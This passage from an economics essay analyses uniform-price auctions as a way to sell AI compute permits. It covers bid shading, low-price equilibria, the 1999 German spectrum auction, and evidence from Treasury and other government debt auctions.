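Uneven shading also sends units to the wrong bidders. If every bidder shaded every bid by $10, the order of the bids wouldn't change, and the units would still go to the bidders that value them most. When shading grows with quantity, a large developer's bid for its tenth block can lose to a small developer's bid for its first, even if the block is worth more to the large developer.

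Ausubel and colleagues consider bidders who each value every unit equally up to some maximum quantity. They prove that every equilibrium of a uniform-price auction with such bidders is inefficient, except when all bidders have the same maximum, that maximum divides evenly into the supply, and bidders with equally good information expect equal value.

Bidders' incentives depend on whether the maximum each can buy divides evenly into the supply. Suppose five developers can each buy up to 25 percent of the compute on sale. The four with the highest values win 25 percent each, and the fifth wins nothing, but its bid sets the price. Each winner is like a one-block buyer and can bid truthfully. If the maximum is instead 35 percent, the Treasury's limit, the top two developers take 70 percent and the third gets the remaining 30 percent. The highest losing bid is then the third developer's bid for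 the 5 percent it didn't get. Because that bid sets the price the third developer pays on everything it wins, it has a reason to bid below its true value.

For a seller of compute permits, a 25 percent limit would be safer than a 35 percent one only if a developer's last permit is worth as much to it as its first. When later permits are worth less, as they are to A and B, a developer's bids for them can set the price it pays for its earlier permits under either limit.

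### How much a bidder shades

When the units are small, we can treat a bidder as choosing a quantity, q. Its rivals' bids determine the price p(q) at which it could win that much. The price rises with q because the bidder has to outbid more of its rivals to win more.

One more unit brings the bidder its value, v(q). It costs the price of the unit, p(q), and it also raises the price of all the other units by a small amount, p′(q) per unit. The bidder does best to stop where the benefit equals the whole cost:

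v(q) = p(q) + q × p′(q)

Rearranged, this is the general condition for shading:

v(q) − p(q) = q × p′(q)

The gap between value and price equals the quantity won times the effect of one more unit on the price. If a developer is winning 10,000 chips and one more would raise the price by 10 cents a chip, it should stop while another chip is still worth $1,000 more to it than the price. A developer winning 100 chips with the same effect on the price should continue until the gap is $10. Another chip would then be worth about $990 more to the large developer than to the small one, so moving some chips from the small developer to the large one would create value. A Vickrey auction closes the gap by basing each winner's payment only on the other bidders' bids.

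The price effect, μ, depends on how rivals bid, and they are shading too. Ausubel and colleagues solve for μ in a simple case with n identical bidders. Each bidder values its first unit at v and each further unit at ρ less than the one before. By the condition above, each bidder offers v − ρq − μq for its last unit, so its bids fall by ρ + μ with every unit.

If the price rises by $1, each rival asks for 1/(ρ + μ) fewer units, and the n − 1 rivals together give up (n − 1)/(ρ + μ). To win one more unit, a bidder must therefore raise the price by

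μ = (ρ + μ)/(n − 1)

which gives μ = ρ/(n − 2). If the supply is Q, each bidder wins Q/n units and shades its bid for the last one by (Q/n) × ρ/(n − 2).

A fair comparison of auctions with different numbers of bidders should keep total demand the same. Let Λ be the rate at which the value of one more unit to the whole market falls as the supply grows. The n bidders share any addition to the supply equally, so Λ = ρ/n. Substituting nΛ for ρ gives

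shading = ΛQ/(n − 2)

The numerator of this fraction, ΛQ, is the drop in value between the first unit sold and the last. Suppose a seller offers many small blocks, and the market values the first at $100 million and the last at $60 million. Truthful bids would give a price of $60 million, and ΛQ is $40 million. The table shows how much equal bidders would lower the price.

| Equal bidders | Shading on the last block ($m) | Price ($m) | Rise in a bidder's gain if it alone shades |
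|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | 20 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 20 | 40 | 6.7% |
| 6 | 10 | 50 | 2.9% |
| 10 | 5 | 55 | 1.0% |
| 22 | 2 | 58 | 0.2% |
| 102 | 0.4 | 59.6 | 0.01% |

The last column covers a bidder whose rivals all bid truthfully. Its best choice is to buy n/(n + 1) of what it would have bought by bidding truthfully, which raises its gain by a fraction of 1/(n² − 1). With six developers that is only about 3 percent, because rivals buy most of what the developer gives up and the price falls by only about $1 million. If all six shade, the price falls by $10 million, and each developer's average gain per block rises from $20 million to $30 million. A developer with a tight deadline and a poor idea of its rivals' demand might not bother to shade for an extra 3 percent, but on a purchase worth billions, that would be enough to pay many analysts to estimate the demand.

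The formula does not apply to two bidders, because no straight-line equilibrium exists in that case. With three or more, identical bidders shade their bids equally and win equal shares, so the blocks still go where they are worth most and only the seller loses. If the bidders differed, the misallocation described above would also occur.

It is less clear how far to trust the figures, because the model assumes that bidders know one another's values and that each further unit is worth less to them. The second assumption may not hold for a developer that needs a minimum number of chips to train a model at all. Kasberger and Woodward (2025) note that under more realistic private information, equilibrium bids are typically too hard to compute. Real developers therefore couldn't be following an exact formula. However, the model's bidders don't need to know the supply in advance, because their schedules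 remain the best ones whatever amount the seller offers.

The formula also helps to explain why shading is less of a worry in Treasury auctions, even though they are fairly concentrated. The last note is worth nearly as much to a bidder as the first. Ausubel and colleagues cite 1998 figures showing that the top five bidders typically bought nearly half of an issue, about the share that five of ten equal bidders would buy. On 23 June 2026, most winning competitive bids for two-year notes were between 4.080 and 4.189 percent, a range of 0.109 percentage points. If that range is a rough guide to the fall in value from the first note to the last, ten equal bidders would each shade by about 0.014 points, or about $26,000 on $100 million of notes. By comparison, ten developers in the table would shade by $5 million on a block worth $60 million, or about 8 percent.

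### The defense: truthful bidding among small bidders

The case for the Treasury's format is strongest when bidders are too small to move the price. As the number of equal bidders grows, ΛQ/(n − 2) shrinks toward zero. Swinkels (2001), in *Efficiency of Large Private Value Auctions*, reached a similar conclusion without assuming identical bidders or straight-line values. He found that uniform-price auctions are generally inefficient but come arbitrarily close to efficiency as they get large. He found the same for pay-as-bid auctions, so efficiency alone is no reason to prefer a single price when there are many bidders.

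The advantage of a single price is that a small bidder needs to know very little. Suppose a developer wants one block, values it at $100 million, and expects the price to be about $60 million. In a uniform-price auction, it can bid $100 million and pay about $60 million. In a pay-as-bid auction, that bid would cost it $100 million, so it should bid a little over $60 million, which requires a good forecast of the price. Adding bidders doesn't remove the incentive to bid below value, because even a very small developer still pays its own bid. Ausubel and colleagues find the same in the straight-line model, where pay-as-bid shading persists as the number of bidders goes to infinity.

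Azevedo and Budish (2016), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, turn this difference into a general test. Economists call rules "strategy-proof" if telling the truth is a participant's best choice whatever the others do and however few they are. A uniform-price auction fails that standard, as developer A's case shows. Azevedo and Budish propose a weaker standard, "strategy-proofness in the large", which a uniform-price auction passes and a pay-as-bid auction fails.

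Their standard relaxes the usual one in two ways. Truthful bidding has to be best only in the limit, as the number of participants grows, and only on average, when the others' reports are independent random draws from the same distribution, which can be any that gives every possible report some chance of occurring. Averaging is necessary because a single bid can sometimes move the price a lot even in a huge auction. Suppose 1,000 blocks are for sale, exactly 1,001 bids are at $75 million or more, one of them at exactly $75 million, and all the rest are at $60 million. A bidder that withdrew one of its winning bids would cut the price for everyone from $75 million to $60 million. But it would have to know that the count was exactly 1,001, and in a large market it almost never could.

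Azevedo and Budish also prove an upper limit on what a bidder can gain by misreporting. For rules like the uniform-price auction's, the limit shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of participants, so 100 times as many participants would cut it to about a tenth. The actual gain may fall much faster, as it does in the table above. The proof doesn't give the limit's starting value, so a seller can't use it to judge whether ten developers are enough.

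More truthful bidding also does not always mean more revenue. In the straight-line model, Ausubel and colleagues find that bidders shade less on average under a single price, yet a pay-as-bid auction with the same bidders raises more money. Including the cost of taking part can reverse the revenue result. A uniform-price auction leaves bidders with more of the gains, which can attract additional bidders, and the extra competition may be worth more to the seller than the higher payments from a pay-as-bid auction.

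They also see an advantage in demand reduction, since a large bidder that cuts back leaves room for smaller ones. B benefited this way when A gave up its third block. A government that wanted more than one or two companies to have frontier compute might accept some lost revenue and misallocation in exchange. But it would be relying on the largest developer to want a low price, and a developer that mainly wanted to keep chips from B wouldn't cut back.

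A more basic limit of the defense is that a large number of bidders doesn't make every bidder small. In Azevedo and Budish's model, the most that any one participant can buy stays fixed while the market grows. Baisa and Burkett's *Large Auctions with a Large Bidder* studies a market in which one participant stays large among countless small ones. The small bidders bid truthfully in the uniform-price auction and shade in the pay-as-bid auction, as the theory of large markets predicts. But any serious bid by the large bidder determines the clearing price under both formats. If a dominant developer still bought a third of the supply in a compute auction, letting in a thousand startups would therefore do little to make it bid truthfully. In the four-block example, the outside buyers keep the price from falling below $60 million, but A still gains by leaving its third block to B, whether there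 is one outside buyer or ten thousand.

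## How a few large bidders can keep the price low

In the four-block example, the outside buyers kept the price from falling below $60 million. Without them, the two developers could get all four blocks for nothing.

### Four free blocks

Suppose A and B each bid $100 million for two blocks and nothing for more. All four bids win, so under highest-losing-bid pricing the price is zero. A gets blocks worth $190 million and B gets blocks worth $170 million.

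To win a third block, A would have to bid more than $100 million for it. One of B's bids would then lose and set the price at $100 million per block, so A would pay $300 million for three blocks worth $270 million to it. B would pay the same for three blocks worth $220 million to it. Neither developer gains by changing its bids, although each would like another block and knows its rival is paying nothing.

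The high bids cost the developers nothing as long as both stop at two blocks, and they needn't be as high as $100 million. If both bid $40 million per block, A could take all four blocks for $160 million, but it would gain $180 million, less than it gains from two free blocks.

When A cut back on its own in the earlier example, it was responding to B's ordinary demand. Here each developer also makes it expensive for the other to expand. Economists call such bids a "steep" schedule because they are high for the amount a bidder expects to win and drop sharply after that.

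The same bids would be a mistake under the Treasury's rule. The lowest accepted bid would be $100 million, so the developers would pay $400 million for blocks worth $360 million to them. To get a low price, one of them has to win its last block with a low bid, which the other can then outbid. If A bids only $10 million for its second block, B can bid $11 million for a third, which is worth $50 million to it, and the price barely changes.

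With two blocks each, one of the developers gains from doing this whenever the price is below about $50 million. A price of $51 million can last if, for example, A bids that much for its second block, both bid $50 million for a third, and B bids truthfully for its first two. The Treasury's rule therefore protects the seller fairly well in this example, but mainly because the blocks are so large.

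### Wilson's share auction

*Auctions of Shares* (Wilson, 1979) studies bidding for fractions of a single divisible good. *Modifying the Uniform-Price Auction to Eliminate 'Collusive-Seeming Equilibria'* (McAdams, 2002) credits it with the first example of a low-price equilibrium of this kind. The example had two bidders who both knew what the good was worth.

A sale of compute permits could work the same way. Suppose a government sells 100,000 permits, and two developers each value every permit at $20,000. Each bids $20,000 for its first permit and steadily less for each further one, down to zero for the 100,000th. At a price of p dollars, B asks for 100,000 − 5p permits, which leaves 5p for A. A's gain is

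5p × (20,000 − p)

A's gain is largest at a price of $10,000, where it wins 50,000 permits and gains $500 million. If A pushed the price up to $12,000, it would win another 10,000 permits but gain only $480 million. A can reach its best price by bidding exactly as B does, and B can reach its own best price by bidding exactly as A does. The government then collects $1 billion for permits worth $2 billion.

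Steeper schedules would produce an even lower price. If both developers' bids fell to zero at the 50,000th permit, each would get 50,000 permits for free. The Treasury's rule of charging the lowest winning bid would barely raise the price. In the $10,000 case, that bid is about 20 cents above the highest losing bid.

The shading formula in the previous section misses this problem because it describes only the straight-line equilibrium, which is one of many. In that equilibrium, shading depends on how much value falls between the first unit and the last, so there is no shading here, where every unit is worth the same. LiCalzi and Pavan (2005), in *Tilting the supply schedule to enhance competition in uniform-price auctions*, prove that when supply is fixed and known, any price from the seller's minimum up to the good's value can be an equilibrium, regardless of the number of bidders.

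Back and Zender (1993), in *Auctions of Divisible Goods*, studied this idea while the Treasury was experimenting with a single price. They call such strategies "self-enforcing" because no bidder needs a promise from the others or a way to punish them. They find that the seller earns less in these equilibria than it would under pay-as-bid pricing. A developer in a pay-as-bid auction has to pay its high bids, so using them to discourage a rival costs it money.

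Bidders may not find a low-price equilibrium even if one exists. LiCalzi and Pavan consider the lowest price the most reasonable prediction because every bidder prefers it, but this seems too strong for developers that differ in size or have never bid against each other. The developers might disagree about how to split the blocks, since A would rather have three than two.

### How a seller could make low prices harder to sustain

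A seller can make the amount on offer uncertain. In a Treasury auction, for example, competitive bidders don't know in advance exactly how much the noncompetitive bids will leave for them. A schedule that works well for one amount may work badly for another. Keloharju, Nyborg and Rydqvist (2005), in *Strategic Behavior and Underpricing in Uniform Price Auctions*, set out Back and Zender's solution for N identical bidders:

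price = v × [1 − (Q/(aN))^(N−1)]

Here v is the value of a unit, Q is the amount left for competitive bidders, and a is how much each bidder would take at a price of zero. N times a must cover at least the largest amount that might be on sale. If it covers exactly that amount, which is the worst case for the seller, the formula gives these prices:

| Equal bidders | Price if noncompetitive bidders take 5% | Price if they take 20% |
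|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% of value | 20% of value |
| 3 | 10% | 36% |
| 6 | 23% | 67% |
| 10 | 37% | 87% |

Uncertainty helps much more when there are several bidders, but prices can still be very low. On 23 June 2026, noncompetitive and foreign official bids took about 1.4 percent of the two-year notes. With ten equal bidders, a share that size would raise the worst-case price to only 12 percent of value, so something else must provide most of the Treasury's protection. McAdams thinks uncertainty about the number of bidders is usually "fatal" to these low-price equilibria, and that large institutions in Treasury auctions face an uncertain number of small bidders. A national compute auction with two or three large developers would have much less of this uncertainty, since each developer would know who the others were.

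Large units and small price steps can also reduce underpricing, as in the example of the four blocks under the Treasury's rule. Kremer and Nyborg, in *Underpricing and market power in uniform price auctions*, prove that a seller can use them to make underpricing as small as it likes, because a bidder can then win substantially more by raising its bid one small step. The Treasury has small price steps, but it sells notes in units of only $100. A compute seller could use much larger units, though this would shut out buyers that need only a few chips.

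The price also depends on how the seller divides units when demand at the stop-out price exceeds supply. The Treasury scales back only the bids at that price. Kremer and Nyborg's *Divisible-good auctions* (2004) shows that this rule lowers equilibrium prices, whereas a simple pro rata rule, which divides units in proportion to each bidder's total demand at the stop-out price, eliminates the underpricing. Suppose A bids high for 50,000 of the 100,000 permits, and B asks for 100,000 at exactly the stop-out price. Under the Treasury's rule, each gets 50,000. Under the pro rata rule, A gets about 33,000 and B about 67,000.

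A's high bids no longer protect its share, so it has to ask for more too, which pushes up the price. The drawback for compute is that a developer might bid far above the price and still get too few chips to train its model because others asked for more than it expected.

McAdams proposes a smaller change: dividing a little cash among bidders that didn't get all they asked for at the clearing price. Each would want to bid slightly more aggressively than the others to collect the whole sum. In his model, any such payment, however small, rules out low-price equilibria in which more than one bidder holds back.

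### Reserve prices and adjustable supply

The simplest protection is a reserve price, below which the seller won't sell. A reserve of $60 million would have the same effect as the outside buyers in the four-block example. But the developers could still keep the price down to the reserve, so the reserve has to be close to what the compute is worth. LiCalzi and Pavan recommend setting it near the expected resale value. The Treasury can look up the market price of similar notes, but a government selling the first compute permits would have no market price to look up.

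If the reserve price were set too high, some compute would go unsold. An owner of idle chips would lose money every day, but a government that had capped compute for safety reasons might not mind if developers built a little less than the cap allowed.

The seller can also keep the right to cut supply after seeing the bids. Steep schedules make this threat credible. In the example where each developer got 50,000 permits for nothing, the government could have used the same bids to sell half as many permits for $10,000 each and raise $500 million. According to LiCalzi and Pavan, Back and Zender showed in 2001 that this right keeps the price at or above (n − 1)/n of the value when there is no reserve. That is half the value with two bidders and five-sixths with six. *Uniform price auctions with profit maximizing seller* (2013) finds that a seller never cuts supply in equilibrium, because the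 possibility of a cut is enough to change the bids.

Alternatively, the seller can promise in advance to sell more at higher prices. A developer could then win extra permits without taking them from a rival. Suppose the government offers r permits at a price of zero and s more for every dollar the price rises. LiCalzi and Pavan's lowest equilibrium price is then

(nv − r/s)/(n + 1)

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. If the government offers 50,000 permits plus five for every dollar, and each permit is worth $20,000, two developers can't hold the price below $10,000. Six can't hold it below about $15,700. In this case, unlike with a fixed supply, more bidders do raise the lowest possible price.

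McAdams (2006), in *Uniform-Price Auctions with Adjustable Supply*, finds a similar benefit when the seller decides how much to sell after seeing the bids. The gap between the price and its competitive level then shrinks with the cube of the number of bidders, so doubling the number of bidders would cut the gap to about an eighth, compared with about half under the usual rule.

If a government caps compute, reserving the right to withhold permits looks more practical than promising to issue extra ones. Strong demand would be a poor reason to relax a limit set for safety. Similarly, the owner of a full data center could hold some chips back but couldn't add more at short notice.

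### Ten frequencies in three rounds

On 28 October 1999, Germany's telecommunications regulator opened an auction of ten blocks of spectrum for GSM mobile phones. Four companies took part. *Low Price Equilibrium in Multi-Unit Auctions* (Grimm, Riedel and Wolfstetter, 2001) reports that observers expected the bidding to last for days, but it ended after three rounds.

The minimum bid was DM 1 million for most blocks. Mannesmann opened with DM 36.36 million on each of the first five blocks, DM 40 million on each of the next four and DM 56 million on the larger tenth block. In the second round, T-Mobil bid DM 40.01 million on each of the first five. The two smaller companies withdrew, and nobody bid in the third round. Mannesmann and T-Mobil won five blocks each and together paid about DM 416 million.

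Mannesmann bid high enough to drive out the smaller companies, which already had plenty of similar spectrum. It also used its bids to suggest how it and T-Mobil could divide the blocks. It bid about 10 percent less for the first five blocks than for the next four, so T-Mobil could outbid it on those five and pay almost the same price as Mannesmann.

Grimm and colleagues argue that the companies didn't need to collude, openly or tacitly. In a simplified model with two identical bidders, they prove that an immediate equal split at the lowest price is the only equilibrium that survives a standard test of whether threats are credible. The model depends on an "activity rule", under which a bidder that reduces the number of blocks it asks for can't increase it later. By bidding on only five blocks, T-Mobil committed itself to asking for no more than five.

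The three economists had advised one of the bidders, so their innocent explanation calls for some caution. They also assume that each company knew what the spectrum was worth to the other. That assumption is plausible for two firms that each had about 40 percent of the same market, but perhaps less so for AI developers with secret research plans.

The German case shows that two large companies can quickly divide identical goods when the split is obvious. Sealed bidders in a Treasury auction might not coordinate as easily, because it has neither public opening bids nor an activity rule. But a developer in a series of sealed auctions could learn of a similar split from the last sale's results.

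### Developers that meet again

Repeated sales can bring back the very low prices that the Treasury's rule prevented in the four-block example. Suppose A and B each bid $1 million for two blocks and nothing for more. A could raise its gain from $188 million to $332 million by bidding $2 million for all four. But if B responded by bidding normally from then on, the price would return to about $51 million and A would gain only $88 million in each later sale. A would be $144 million better off in the first sale but $100 million worse off in each later one, so it might well keep bidding for only two blocks if at least two more sales were to follow.

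Restraint could break down in a race to build more capable AI, because a developer that expected one quarter's extra compute to put it permanently ahead wouldn't care much about higher prices later. Restraint is also harder to maintain with six bidders than with two. With two, A can work out B's purchases by subtracting its own from the total, even if the seller keeps the results secret. With six, A might see that someone had bought more but not know whom to punish.

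This restraint is tacit if each developer expects the others to hold back. US antitrust law generally doesn't forbid tacit restraint, because it involves no agreement. Agreeing on bids or on who wins which blocks would be bid rigging, which is a crime. Klemperer (2002) calls uniform-price auctions "very vulnerable to collusion" and wants stronger antitrust policy in auction markets. But the auction's outcome could be the same with or without an agreement, so a regulator would usually need evidence from outside the bids to prove one.

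An openly agreed slowdown in AI development is a different matter, since its purpose would be to reduce risk, but it may still raise antitrust questions. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The allegations concern the pace of development, so they are not evidence that anyone has rigged bids for compute.

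Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. If governments auctioned compute, a waiver would have to exclude any discussion of bids. Even talks about training schedules could be a problem, because each developer would learn roughly how much compute the others planned to buy.

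A lawful slowdown could also lower the price without any shading. Suppose a safety rule left A and B with no use for more than two blocks each. Each would truthfully bid nothing for a third block, so the price would be zero under highest-losing-bid pricing. A seller couldn't tell those bids from a tacit division of the market and would need a reserve price in either case.

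## What bidders have done in real uniform-price auctions

### The Treasury's trial

In September 1992, the U.S. Treasury began testing single-price auctions by using them for all two-year and five-year notes, while three-year and ten-year notes stayed under pay-as-bid rules. It wanted to know whether a single price would lower its borrowing costs by encouraging more aggressive bids, and whether it would spread new debt among more buyers. Malvey and Archibald reported the results in October 1998, and the Treasury extended the format to all its marketable securities at about the same time.

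Auction yields from different months aren't directly comparable, because interest rates keep changing. Malvey and Archibald therefore used the "when-issued" market, in which traders buy and sell a note shortly before the Treasury issues it. They subtracted the when-issued yield at the time of each auction from the auction yield. A positive gap means that winning bidders got the notes more cheaply than they could have in that market.

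For two-year notes, the average gap fell from 0.41 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) under pay-as-bid rules to 0.20 under a single price. For five-year notes, it fell from 0.33 to 0.22. The gaps for three-year and ten-year notes rose over the same period, so a general improvement in the market probably didn't cause the declines.

The drop of 0.21 basis points is worth about $4,000 on $100 million of two-year notes, or $2.8 million on a sale the size of the one on 23 June 2026. It is far smaller than Friedman's 1991 prediction, which *Auction Mechanisms and Treasury Revenue* (Barbosa, De Silva and colleagues, 2021) puts at 75 basis points.

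Neither drop was statistically significant. For two-year notes, the standard errors in Malvey and Archibald's charts imply that the drop has a standard error of about 0.20 basis points, nearly as large as the drop itself. They got a firmer result by testing each format separately, finding that the gap was significantly above zero under pay-as-bid rules but not under a single price. They concluded, "albeit not strongly", that a single price probably raised at least as much money.

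The second test is less convincing than it looks because single-price results were also much noisier, so it could easily miss a small average gap. The auction yield came in below the when-issued yield in 70 of the 138 single-price sales, which almost never happened under pay-as-bid rules. Lawrence Summers, then deputy secretary of the Treasury, wrote in the foreword that the findings showed a single price could cut borrowing costs, a stronger claim than the data support.

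Goldreich, in *Underpricing in Discriminatory and Uniform-Price Treasury Auctions*, also compared auction prices with simultaneous market prices. He found that the Treasury still sold its debt for slightly less than the market price under the uniform-price format, but the shortfall was about half what it had been under the discriminatory format.

The evidence on who bought the notes is stronger. The five largest bidders' share of two-year notes fell from about 45 to 35 percent, and their share of five-year notes from about 53 to 36 percent. Both drops were statistically significant. The largest bidders' shares of three-year and ten-year notes, which were sold under pay-as-bid rules, stayed about the same or rose.

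The single price didn't bring in the new groups of small bidders that Friedman had expected. The dealers' large customers at first raised their share from about 17 percent to 25 percent, but by 1998 some seemed to have gone back to buying from dealers after the auction. The biggest dealers' shares had also begun to rise slowly again. Malvey and Archibald think the dealers had learned how to bid under the new rules. A seller that tries an auction format for only a year might therefore overestimate how well it works.

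The trial didn't test whether anyone bid truthfully. Bids became more spread out, partly because a bidder that badly wanted notes could now bid well above the market price without paying that much. Some large dealers split their orders into several smaller bids, some above the market price and some below. Such bids don't reliably show what the notes were worth to each dealer.

### Working out values from bids

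Researchers can estimate what a bidder was willing to pay by applying the shading formula in reverse. They multiply the quantity the bidder won by the bidder's effect on the price, then add the result to the price. Auction records contain both the quantity and the rival bids that determine this effect.

Hortaçsu, Kastl and Zhang (2017), in *Bid Shading and Bidder Surplus in the U.S. Treasury Auction System*, applied this method to 975 single-price auctions from July 2009 to October 2013, in which the Treasury sold $27.3 trillion of bills and notes. For each auction, they repeatedly drew a random set of rival bids from those submitted and calculated the price at which the sale would have cleared. From these prices, they estimated the range a bidder could reasonably have expected and how much the expected price would rise if the bidder asked for slightly more securities.

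Suppose a dealer wins $3 billion of notes, and asking for another $100 million would raise the price by 0.05 cents per $100 of notes. The dealer would pay that increase on all 30 lots of $100 million it is already buying, so the last lot must be worth 30 × 0.05, or 1.5 cents per $100, more to the dealer than the price. If the last lot were worth more than that, the dealer should have asked for more.

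The method assumes that each bidder maximizes its expected profit, has a realistic idea of how others will bid, and doesn't collude. It also assumes that one bidder's information wouldn't change another's view of what the notes are worth. If dealers bid out of habit or fixed their bids together, the estimated values would be wrong.

In the raw bids from note auctions, primary dealers asked for yields about 6 basis points higher than direct bidders did and 11 higher than indirect bidders did, which means they offered lower prices. They did so because they shaded their bids more. Hortaçsu and colleagues estimate that dealers valued the notes more than other bidders of the same size did, by about 1 basis point compared with direct bidders and 6 compared with indirect bidders.

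Without the adjustment for size, dealers shaded their bids for notes by about 5 basis points more than direct bidders and 13 more than indirect bidders. For bills, the differences were 1.9 and 3.5 basis points. Larger bidders also shaded more, as the theory predicts. A bidder that asked for 10 percent of a note issue shaded about 3 basis points more than a very small bidder of the same type.

These figures are differences between groups, not evidence that dealers bid 13 basis points below value. In note auctions, the average dealer bid about 2 basis points above its estimated value for the last notes it asked for, and the average indirect bidder about 15 above. Bidding above value can make sense for a bidder that uses only a few prices. A fund that makes one bid for $100 million of notes offers the same price for the first million as for the last. Lowering that price would risk losing all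 the notes, and the fund usually pays less than it bid anyway. The 13-point difference therefore partly reflects overbidding by other bidders.

Hortaçsu and colleagues also use a second measure, closer to the formula, which compares a bidder's value with the price it expects to pay if a given bid is the marginal one. By this measure, dealers shade their bids for bills by about 1.2 basis points, direct bidders by 0.3 and indirect bidders by almost nothing.

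The next table shows the winners' surplus (what they would have been willing to pay minus what they paid) and the efficiency loss (the value lost when securities don't go to the bidders who value them most). Both are in basis points of the amount sold, whereas the shading figures are in basis points of yield. A one-basis-point change in a ten-year note's yield changes its price by about eight basis points. The last column is calculated from their totals.

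| Security | Average sale ($bn) | Dealers' surplus (bp) | Other bidders' surplus (bp) | Efficiency loss (bp) | All bidders' surplus per sale ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-week bill | 31.9 | 0.04 | under 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.1 |
| 52-week bill | 24.3 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 2 |
| 2-year note | 34.7 | 7.40 | 2.06 | 2.08 | 33 |
| 5-year note | 34.3 | 13.07 | 3.26 | 4.50 | 56 |
| 10-year note | 20.5 | 22.22 | 5.31 | 6.41 | 56 |

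Across all the auctions, bidders' surplus averaged about 3 basis points and the efficiency loss about 2. On the average sale of $28 billion, those come to about $8.4 million and $5.6 million. The losses are larger for long-term notes, where bidders disagree more about their value. One bidder might want a ten-year note as collateral, another to resell and a third as a long-term investment, while a four-week bill is nearly the same thing to everyone.

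Shading accounts for only part of the surplus. Truthful bidders would still keep some, because they value the first notes they buy more than the last. Somaini (2014), discussing the study, pointed out that the surplus is an upper bound on what taxpayers could save. Hortaçsu and colleagues add the efficiency loss to the surplus and conclude that changing the auction format could save the Treasury at most about 5 basis points. They add that the actual saving would be lower, because any auction has to leave bidders some reason to take part.

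They also raise doubts about the Treasury's earlier yardstick. In most of their sample, the auction price was higher than the when-issued price shortly before bidding closed, so by Malvey and Archibald's measure the winners overpaid. But a dealer that wants several billion dollars of notes can't buy them all in the when-issued market without pushing the price up. Dealers might also hold back in that market to avoid raising the auction price, in which case the when-issued price would be too low a yardstick. A future market price for computing time would have the same problem if the big auction bidders also did most of the trading.

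Some of the dealers' surplus may come from seeing their customers' bids. In note auctions, each extra customer bid a dealer handled was associated with about $200,000 more surplus for that dealer. Dealers handled 2.5 such bids on average, which comes to about a quarter of their surplus. But dealers with many customers may have more use for the notes, so the information could be worth less than this suggests.

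### Which format raises more money

A government deciding how to sell compute permits would also want to know how much money each auction format raises. Theory doesn't give a general ranking, because the answer depends on how many bidders there are, how similar they are, how much they dislike risk, and whether they value the good differently or only have different information about it.

Once researchers have estimated bidders' values with the same backward method, they can work out how those bidders would have fared under other rules. Hortacsu and McAdams (2010), in *Mechanism Choice and Strategic Bidding in Divisible Good Auctions*, did this for Turkish government debt, which was sold in pay-as-bid auctions. They concluded that switching to a uniform-price or Vickrey auction wouldn't have raised significantly more money, and that bidders' surplus would have risen by at most 0.02 percent.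 Work on Czech auctions also found only small differences in revenue between formats.

South Korea switched its Treasury auctions from pay-as-bid to uniform pricing. According to Barbosa and colleagues, research on the switch found that pay-as-bid pricing raised slightly more revenue and was better at getting the securities to the institutions that valued them most. The difference in revenue was small because the market was competitive.

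A single switch like Korea's, or the US Treasury's in 1992, may have coincided with other changes. Barbosa and colleagues had much better evidence from China. Between 2012 and 2015, two state-owned banks, the China Development Bank and the Export-Import Bank, alternated between the two formats without announcing an experiment. They held 348 auctions, 188 of them uniform-price, and sold bonds worth about $291 billion. Bidders learned the format only three business days before each sale.

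The two formats produced almost the same yields. After allowing for the previous day's market yield, the estimated difference ranged from 0.1 to 0.8 basis points in the main tests and wasn't statistically significant. The estimated effect of using uniform pricing in every auction ranged from a loss of 233 million yuan to a gain of 312 million, or −0.012 to +0.016 percent of the 1.95 trillion yuan raised.

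This is the most convincing comparison of revenue, although it couldn't really test Friedman's argument that a single price would attract more bidders. Chinese primary dealers have to bid and win often to keep their status, so they had good reason to take part whatever the format, unlike a startup deciding whether to bid for compute.

Other studies disagree about which auction format is better. Barbosa and colleagues list research on Zambia, Mexico and France that favors uniform pricing, and research on the United States in the 1970s that favors pay-as-bid. Two of the studies they list used French data but reached opposite conclusions, so the choice of statistical model evidently matters as well as the country. Most of the research they cite found no significant difference.

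One possible reason is that governments adjust the other rules to suit whichever format they have. VoxEU's *Selling homogeneous goods* describes a theoretical result by Pycia and Woodward that the two formats raise the same revenue and produce the same outcomes if the seller chooses the best reserve price and the best level of uncertainty about supply. A treasury that has spent decades refining its auctions may be close to those choices. A government selling compute permits for the first time probably wouldn't be, so it shouldn't count on the format making little difference.

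Equal revenue under both formats does not show that bidders are truthful under a single price, since shading can cost the seller about the same in each.

### Experiments with sports cards and students

Researchers can isolate demand reduction better by running their own auctions. For *Demand Reduction in Multiunit Auctions* (2000), List and Lucking-Reiley sold sports cards at a collectors' show in Orlando, Florida, in June 1998. In each of 164 auctions, two people submitted sealed bids for two identical cards. In half of the auctions, winners paid a uniform price equal to the highest losing bid, and the other half used Vickrey pricing. No one took part in more than one auction.

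In theory, first bids are the same under both rules, and any difference in second bids is demand reduction. The table has the average results for the two expensive cards, each with a list price of about $70.

| Card and bidders | Pricing rule | First bid | Second bid | Each bidder won one card | Revenue for both cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barry Sanders, collectors | Vickrey | $51.82 | $28.82 | 56% | $51.06 |
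| Barry Sanders, collectors | Uniform price | $62.35 | $16.62 | 85% | $48.71 |
| Cal Ripken Jr., card dealers | Vickrey | $49.60 | $41.77 | 23% | $72.87 |
| Cal Ripken Jr., card dealers | Uniform price | $62.67 | $30.60 | 87% | $76.13 |

Collectors' bids for a second card were 42 percent lower under uniform pricing than under Vickrey pricing, and card dealers' were 27 percent lower. This changed who got the cards, especially among the dealers. One dealer usually won both Ripken cards under Vickrey pricing, while the dealers nearly always got one each under uniform pricing. List and Lucking-Reiley couldn't observe what the cards were worth to the bidders, so they can't say how much value the extra splitting destroyed.

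For cards worth $3, the differences in second bids were small and not statistically significant. People may not bother to work out a strategic bid when so little is at stake. The $70 cards are presumably a better guide to how a developer would bid billions of dollars, though both kinds of card are very different from a data center.

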